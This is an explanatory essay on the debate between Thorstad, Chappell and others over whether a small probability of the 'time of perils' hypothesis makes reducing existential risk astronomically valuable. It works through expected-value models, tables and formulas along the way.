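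Physicists faced a similar confusion when people worried that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* accepts that the decision to run an experiment must take its benefits into account, but points out that no benefit could make the risk negligible. Similarly, a precaution can be well worth taking even if the risk is no higher than the critics say.

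## Whether a small chance of enormous stakes is enough

The last section weighed the expense of precautions against their benefits to people who are alive now or soon will be. Longtermists often also count the people who might live long after that. If humanity could last for a billion years, the loss from extinction would be far greater than eight billion lives, and a tiny cut in its probability might do more good than any health charity. A donor who accepts this may not care much whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 600.

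Thorstad argued in 2022 that the size of the risk matters a great deal and that high risk weakens the longtermist case. Chappell replied in October 2025, and Thorstad answered him that December.

### Why high risk means a short future

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts from the constant-risk model in the first section, which Ord presented in an appendix to *The Precipice*. In this model, every century has the same value $v$ and the same extinction risk $r$, so if $r$ is 20%, humanity can expect only four more centuries.

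Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks alone. Its value is just

$$f \times v$$

The value of a proportional cut in risk does not depend on the risk $r$. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more danger, but there is less future to save, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one extra century.

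Thorstad tries several changes that might restore a huge value to cutting the risk. If later centuries are better than this one, cutting the risk is worth more, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century at a risk of 20%, and about five million times at a risk of 0.02%. Cutting the risk by 10% in *every* future century helps even less, and at a risk of 20% it is worth five-ninths of the value of a century.

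The argument appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* the following year. *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) notes that people often assume instead that pessimism is a good way to argue for reducing the risk.

### The time of perils

A pessimist can avoid this problem by adopting the *time of perils hypothesis*, according to which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring dangerous technology and either learning to control it or perishing.

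If the danger lasts for $N$ centuries, the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ becomes

$$f v\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}$$

where $V_{\text{safe}}$ is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first part can never exceed the value of one century, so any enormous value has to come from the second. There, $f\,r$ is the probability of catastrophe that the project removes, and $(1-r)^{N-1}$ is the chance of getting through the remaining dangerous centuries. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut is worth, in present centuries, if the risk is 20% until the danger passes:

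| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. *High risk, low reward*, the journal version of the paper, compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

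Thorstad then looks for reasons to believe the hypothesis. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would cut the risk several thousandfold. Others hope that settling other planets will make humanity hard to wipe out. Thorstad grants that this would help protect against asteroids, but Ord thinks nearly all the risk comes from human activity, and a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligent machine that had conquered the Earth.

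Thorstad thinks the best argument is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more and more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which pessimists themselves deny.

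Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils by managing every other risk, which he says raises too many questions for one paper. That is a fair reason, but many of the people he is answering rely on this argument.

The 2022 abstract says the hypothesis is "probably false", and the conclusion calls the arguments for it "inconclusive". Chappell's reply is mainly about those words.

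### Chappell's reply

Chappell called his post "Rule High Stakes In, Not Out". He argues that a hypothesis can be probably false and still determine what people should do. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model on which reducing existential risk has a value of 1, and gives 1% to a model on which it has a value of a million. The expected value is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 10{,}000$$

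The model that is almost certainly right contributes practically nothing to the expected value. Chappell says that critics can show the stakes are low only by showing that the most favourable scenario is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so".

This point is about *model uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which description of the world is right rather than uncertainty within one description. Chappell later used the term "best model fallacy" for the mistake he had in mind, which is to pick the most likely model and calculate everything within it, as if the others had no probability.

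It is easy to average the risks when one should average the expected futures, and the error can be large. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk per century is 20%, and a 1% chance that it is 0.01%. The average risk is about 19.8%, which suggests that humanity has about four centuries left. But the average expected future is about 104 centuries, because the safe world would last for nearly ten thousand. Commenters on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* had made a similar point years before. One compared humanity to a sports team that an analyst expects to win 30% of its games. If the team wins more than half of them, it was probably better than the analyst thought rather than lucky.

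A long expected future isn't by itself a reason to work on existential risk, though. Risk is constant in both of these worlds, so a 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century in either, and therefore also on average. The cut is worth no more in the safe world, despite its longer future, because there is less risk to cut. Another commenter on the forum version warned against combining the danger of one kind of world with the long future of another. So Chappell has to assign his 1% to a world that is dangerous now and safe later.

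Even then, 1% may not be enough. In the most favourable entry in Thorstad's table, a 10% cut in risk is worth 160 centuries. With 1% credence in that scenario and 99% in constant risk, the cut is worth about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times the tenth of a century it is worth under constant risk alone, but it is not astronomical. If the later risk were one in ten million per century instead of 0.01%, the same 1% credence would make the cut worth about 1,600 centuries. Assuming an even safer future can make the value arbitrarily large, but the claim that the future will be that safe is also stronger, and a reader may reasonably give it less than 1% credence.

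### The chance that an argument is flawed

Chappell took part of his reasoning from Ord and colleagues, whose 2008 paper on tiny probabilities appeared in a journal in 2010. They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let $s$ be the chance that the argument is sound, $p$ the probability of catastrophe if it is, and $q$ the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed. The probability a reader should use is then

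$$s\,p + (1-s)\,q$$

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If anything, 1 in 1,000 is too low for the chance of a flaw. One statistical study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

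The formula works well against a sceptic who offers a tiny number and treats it as final, but it doesn't supply a value for the second term. If the catastrophe would have a probability of only one in a billion even if the argument failed, the flaw would make no difference. Similarly, if Thorstad's argument against the time of perils hypothesis has a 10% chance of being flawed, that possibility contributes one percentage point to the hypothesis's probability only if the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true when his argument is flawed. A reader who puts that second chance at one in a million will end up at one in ten million.

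Ord and colleagues acknowledge that extra uncertainty raises extremely low probabilities, lowers extremely high ones, and barely changes moderate ones. Someone who puts existential risk at 1 in 600, but sees a 1% chance that their reasoning is flawed and the risk is really 10%, should raise their estimate to about 1 in 380. That is still less than a sixtieth of Ord's estimate of 1 in 6.

### Bentham's Bulldog and the very large numbers

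The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a bolder version of the same reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He was answering Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which attacks some famous calculations of what is at stake. In one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which comes to $10^{16}$ lives, and so valued a one-in-a-hundred-million cut in existential risk at a hundred million lives. Thorstad points out that such a cut is larger than it sounds. If the risk is constant, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years.

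Bentham's Bulldog answers that people shouldn't be sure the risk is constant. For the sake of argument, he grants only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to nearly zero, and only a 10% chance that, if it averts one catastrophe, it will survive long enough to do so. Together these assumptions make reducing existential risk a hundred times less valuable. But some estimates put the number of happy people the future could hold at $10^{52}$. If that figure has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is still $10^{48}$. Lowering the probability of extinction by one part in $10^{20}$ would then save an expected $10^{28}$ lives, or $10^{26}$ after dividing by a hundred.

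The arithmetic is right, and it shows why ordinary doubts don't trouble him. If he lowered the first 10% to one in a billion, he would still have $10^{18}$ lives. The conclusion survives because the starting number is so large, but that also makes the conclusion hard to use. Nobody could tell whether a project had changed the probability of extinction by one part in $10^{20}$, or in which direction.

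He goes further and says that the expected value is probably infinite, since there is some chance that people will discover how to create infinitely many happy minds. A commenter pointed out that some chance of that discovery remains whatever a donor does, so giving to malaria nets also has infinite expected value, and the calculation no longer favours one choice over another.

Another commenter thought that the argument had quietly changed. The original argument was that dangerous technology threatens a great many future people. The new one also depends on some technology removing nearly all other risks, and on a small chance that the population then becomes enormous. Donors who accepted the original argument might not accept this one.

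### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad answered both writers in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, published on 26 December 2025. He calls their move the "nontrivial probability gambit". When someone questions a claim about the future, the defender replies that the claim surely deserves *some* probability, and that the stakes are so large that even a small probability matters.

Thorstad's first objection is that either side can keep inventing possibilities with enormous stakes. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Critics have long replied that there might instead be a god who punishes believers, or one who punishes believers not named Carol. Thorstad calls this exchange the *naming game*, and the only way to end it is to argue about which possibilities are likelier. He offers his own examples of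 possible futures, including the endless Christmas carols mentioned earlier and a dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time.

One forum commenter explained why the carols are a poor match for the time of perils hypothesis. Hardly anybody wants to make everyone listen to carols forever, but almost everybody wants to avoid dying in a disaster, and people probably always have. That is a reason to expect people to work towards lasting safety, and it makes the hypothesis far more likely than an arbitrary story. It doesn't show that they will succeed, or that they will cut the risk by a factor of ten thousand and keep it there.

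Thorstad also says that very low probabilities are common, and he would happily put the carols below $10^{-100}$. The strong version of the time of perils combines several bold claims, and defenders usually add rapid growth in population and welfare. He doesn't think the combination obviously deserves a probability of 1%, or even $10^{-15}$. How far this argument lowers a probability depends on how specific the claim is (see the section on the burden of proof), and this claim is very specific.

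His best point is about repetition. Return to the model with a value of a million. If it depends on three independent claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, its contribution is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1$$

The advantage has disappeared, and Thorstad plans to use this against longtermism as a whole, in what he calls "shedding zeroes". Each objection only has to reduce longtermism's advantage by a few orders of magnitude, and together they may eliminate it. Defenders argue that a small chance of enormous stakes is enough when they discuss the time of perils, the size of future populations, and whether expected value is the right way to make decisions. Bentham's Bulldog applied the argument to that last question three days after using it against Thorstad.

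How many times a defender can discount the stakes to 1% depends on the number of lives at the start. Bostrom's estimate for a future confined to Earth is $10^{16}$ lives, about six orders of magnitude more than the present population. Each discount removes two orders of magnitude, so three discounts reduce the figure to about the present population. Starting from $10^{48}$ expected lives, it would take nineteen.

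However, the probability might become too small to count before that. Some philosophers think people should ignore sufficiently tiny probabilities, partly to avoid Pascal's mugging. Thorstad cites Bradley Monton's threshold of $5 \times 10^{-16}$, which is much lower than most others have proposed. Eight independent steps, each with a 1% chance, have a joint probability of $10^{-16}$, which is below that threshold. If the project also has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, six steps are enough to fall below it.

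This arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent, and they may not be. If people build a superintelligent AI that does what they want, it might reduce the other risks, keep them low and make very large populations possible. Someone could give the first of these effects a probability of 1%, and each of the other two 50% if the first occurs. The probability of all three would be 0.25%, so an outcome valued at a million would still add 2,500 to the expected value. Repeating the gambit therefore lowers the expected value quickly when each use answers a separate doubt, but much more slowly when one development would settle several doubts at once.

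### Who misread whom

Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said his post was about how expected value works, and the 1% was only an illustration for readers who found it reasonable. He hadn't tried to persuade anyone who thought the right probability was negligible. He had also mentioned that opposite high stakes might cancel out, which he thought answered the many-gods objection.

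Thorstad answered that his academic readers already know uncertainty matters, and that he leaves his own credences out of papers for the reasons given earlier. He urged Chappell to write about the probabilities and values they disagree about instead of accusing philosophers of elementary mistakes. Chappell replied that the mistake wasn't elementary, since other senior philosophers had made it in print.

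Each of them has a fair complaint. The 2022 abstract does go straight from "probably false" to a doubt about the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk, so a reader could easily think the first establishes the second. The journal version is more careful, saying only that the hypothesis is "not well supported" and that reducing the risk may be valuable, "but perhaps not astronomically so". Neither says how improbable the hypothesis would have to be to justify that doubt.

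Thorstad clearly understood the point, however. When a reader of the forum version asked what would follow if the time of perils hypothesis had only a small chance of being true, he agreed that a one-in-a-million chance could be enough to give astronomical value on many assumptions. He then made the same points about shedding zeroes and low priors that he would make to Chappell three years later. He added that without a good argument for the hypothesis, most people might not give it even a one-in-a-billion chance.

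Chappell's defence of himself is also incomplete. His post said that the time of perils hypothesis "can (and should)" shape people's judgements of expected value. It follows from the mathematics that the hypothesis can shape them, but it should do so only if it is probable enough, and he offered little new evidence that it is.

### Adding up everything else

A commenter also found a gap in the mathematics. An expected value sums over *all* possible outcomes, so one large positive term doesn't guarantee a large total. For example, a normal distribution centred on zero includes enormous positive values with small probabilities, but its average is still zero.

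Bad outcomes can cancel out good ones without matching them in size or probability. Suppose reducing the risk has a 1% chance of being worth a million and a 10% chance of being worth minus 100,000, perhaps because humanity survives into a miserable future. These possibilities contribute 10,000 and −10,000 to the expected value, so they cancel. Thorstad had said in 2022 that the possibility of a bad future would lower longtermist estimates of value by another factor of ten. The reduction could be larger, since that possibility can also make the expected value negative.

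Chappell answered that people can't model every possible future and need rules of thumb. That is reasonable, and if good futures are much more likely than bad ones, his rule will usually give the right answer. But the rule then depends on a judgement about how the future will go, and doesn't follow from how expected value works alone.

Vasco Grilo objected that people choose their weights without taking the stakes into account. They give a few per cent to a scenario even when they notice that it is worth a billion times more than the others, because a few per cent feels modest. As a silly illustration, he imagined asking seven-year-olds what power of distance gravity weakens with. The right answer is the second power. If 60% of the children said the second power, 20% the twentieth and 20% the two hundredth, the average would be about the forty-fifth, an absurd result that comes from wrongly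 treating the children's votes as probabilities.

In his view, credence in a scenario should usually fall faster than its value rises. For example, a series of scenarios might be worth 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If each is twenty times less likely than the one before, starting at 1 in 20, their contributions to expected value are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the total never exceeds 1. If each is only five times less likely, the contributions double at every step and the total grows without limit.

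Bentham's Bulldog answers this kind of argument by saying that nobody can be certain credence should fall so quickly, and that even a small chance that it should fall slowly brings the enormous values back. A critic can ask why that small chance should be 1% rather than a number that shrinks along with the other credences. Chappell conceded that Grilo's rule resembles the way he himself dismisses Pascal's muggers, but he finds the time of perils much more credible than a mugger's promise.

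Grilo also pointed out that a wonderful future can be fairly likely while its probability is very hard to change. Suppose ten billion people face a 10% risk of extinction this decade and then none ever again. If a project to remove that risk only delayed extinction by a second, it would add about 317 years of human life, spread over everyone alive, even though removing the risk might seem to have infinite value. Chappell replied that other possibilities offer far longer delays, and that these provide the high expected value. He is right, but a defender still has to say how likely a particular project is to produce one of them.

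### How low must later risks be?

One commenter tried to turn the charge of overconfidence against Chappell. If one person gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10% and another gives it $10^{-20}$, the second seems wildly overconfident. But the commenter argued that if both are asked about the risk of extinction in some distant century, the first person gives the absurdly small number. That person is committed to a real chance of a very long future, which humanity can have only if the risk in almost every later century is tiny.

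Chappell replied that the risk could be 1 in 1,000 in the 50th century and then halve every century. The commenter answered that the risk in the 100th century would then be about $10^{-18}$, an estimate that still seemed much too confident.

Then the commenter withdrew the objection. The risk doesn't have to fall that fast. Suppose it is 1 in 2 in the second century, 1 in 3 in the third, and $1/N$ in the $N$th. In the 100th century it would be 1%, and in the millionth it would be one in a million. None of these looks overconfident, since anyone who has survived a million centuries has good reason to think the next one is fairly safe. The chance of surviving through the $N$th century is

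$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \cdots \times \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac{1}{N}$$

The expected number of centuries is the sum of these chances, $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \cdots$, which has no upper limit. So a person can assign the future an infinite expected length without claiming that any particular century is absurdly safe.

The retraction is correct, and it removes a tempting argument for dismissing the time of perils. But the sum grows very slowly. Suppose the risk is Ord's 1 in 6 this century, then 1 in 7, then 1 in 8, and so on. Humanity could then expect to survive for about 72 of the next ten million centuries, compared with five if the risk stayed at 1 in 6. A 10% cut in this century's risk would add about one and a half centuries. To get an astronomical value, the defender has to make later centuries far more valuable than this one, count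 what happens after the first billion years, or return to a faster fall in risk and defend the tiny risks that come with it.

### What probability does the hypothesis deserve?

Chappell and Thorstad agree that a hypothesis can matter in an expected value calculation without being probable, so calling the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" doesn't make it irrelevant. They also agree that a hypothesis stops mattering at some low enough probability. David Mathers, who commented on the exchange, thought the real dispute was whether that probability is very low, and said he would probably side with Chappell if "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000.

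Neither of them gave much evidence about this in 2025. The best attempt to give some is an older comment on the forum version of Thorstad's paper. The commenter thought that humanity was more than 50% likely to reach a lasting state of safety if it survived the next few centuries. They expected wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation to stop pandemics, and aligned AI to block unaligned AI. They thought AI systems could even enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The commenter said that the stakes are astronomical unless Thorstad can be far more than 99% sure that nothing like this will happen. Chappell finds a similar argument by the researcher Carl Shulman reasonably plausible.

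This is an argument for the hypothesis itself, which is what Thorstad asks for, and it makes a credence of one in a billion hard to defend. It also relies heavily on AI, so his published objections mostly don't apply to it. But an AI police force that nobody could remove for a billion years might be very good at preventing extinction and still be the kind of permanent dictatorship that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Occasional lapses in safety would also eliminate most of the value. If the later risk were zero except in one century out of every hundred, when it returned to 20%, humanity could expect only about 500 further centuries.

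Ord's 1 in 6 is an input to these calculations, so their results can't support it. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a very safe future, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 83 times as much when the risk is 1 in 6 as when it is 1 in 600. But someone who starts with $10^{26}$ lives still has a very large number after dividing by 83, and so has little reason to check whether Ord's figure is inflated.
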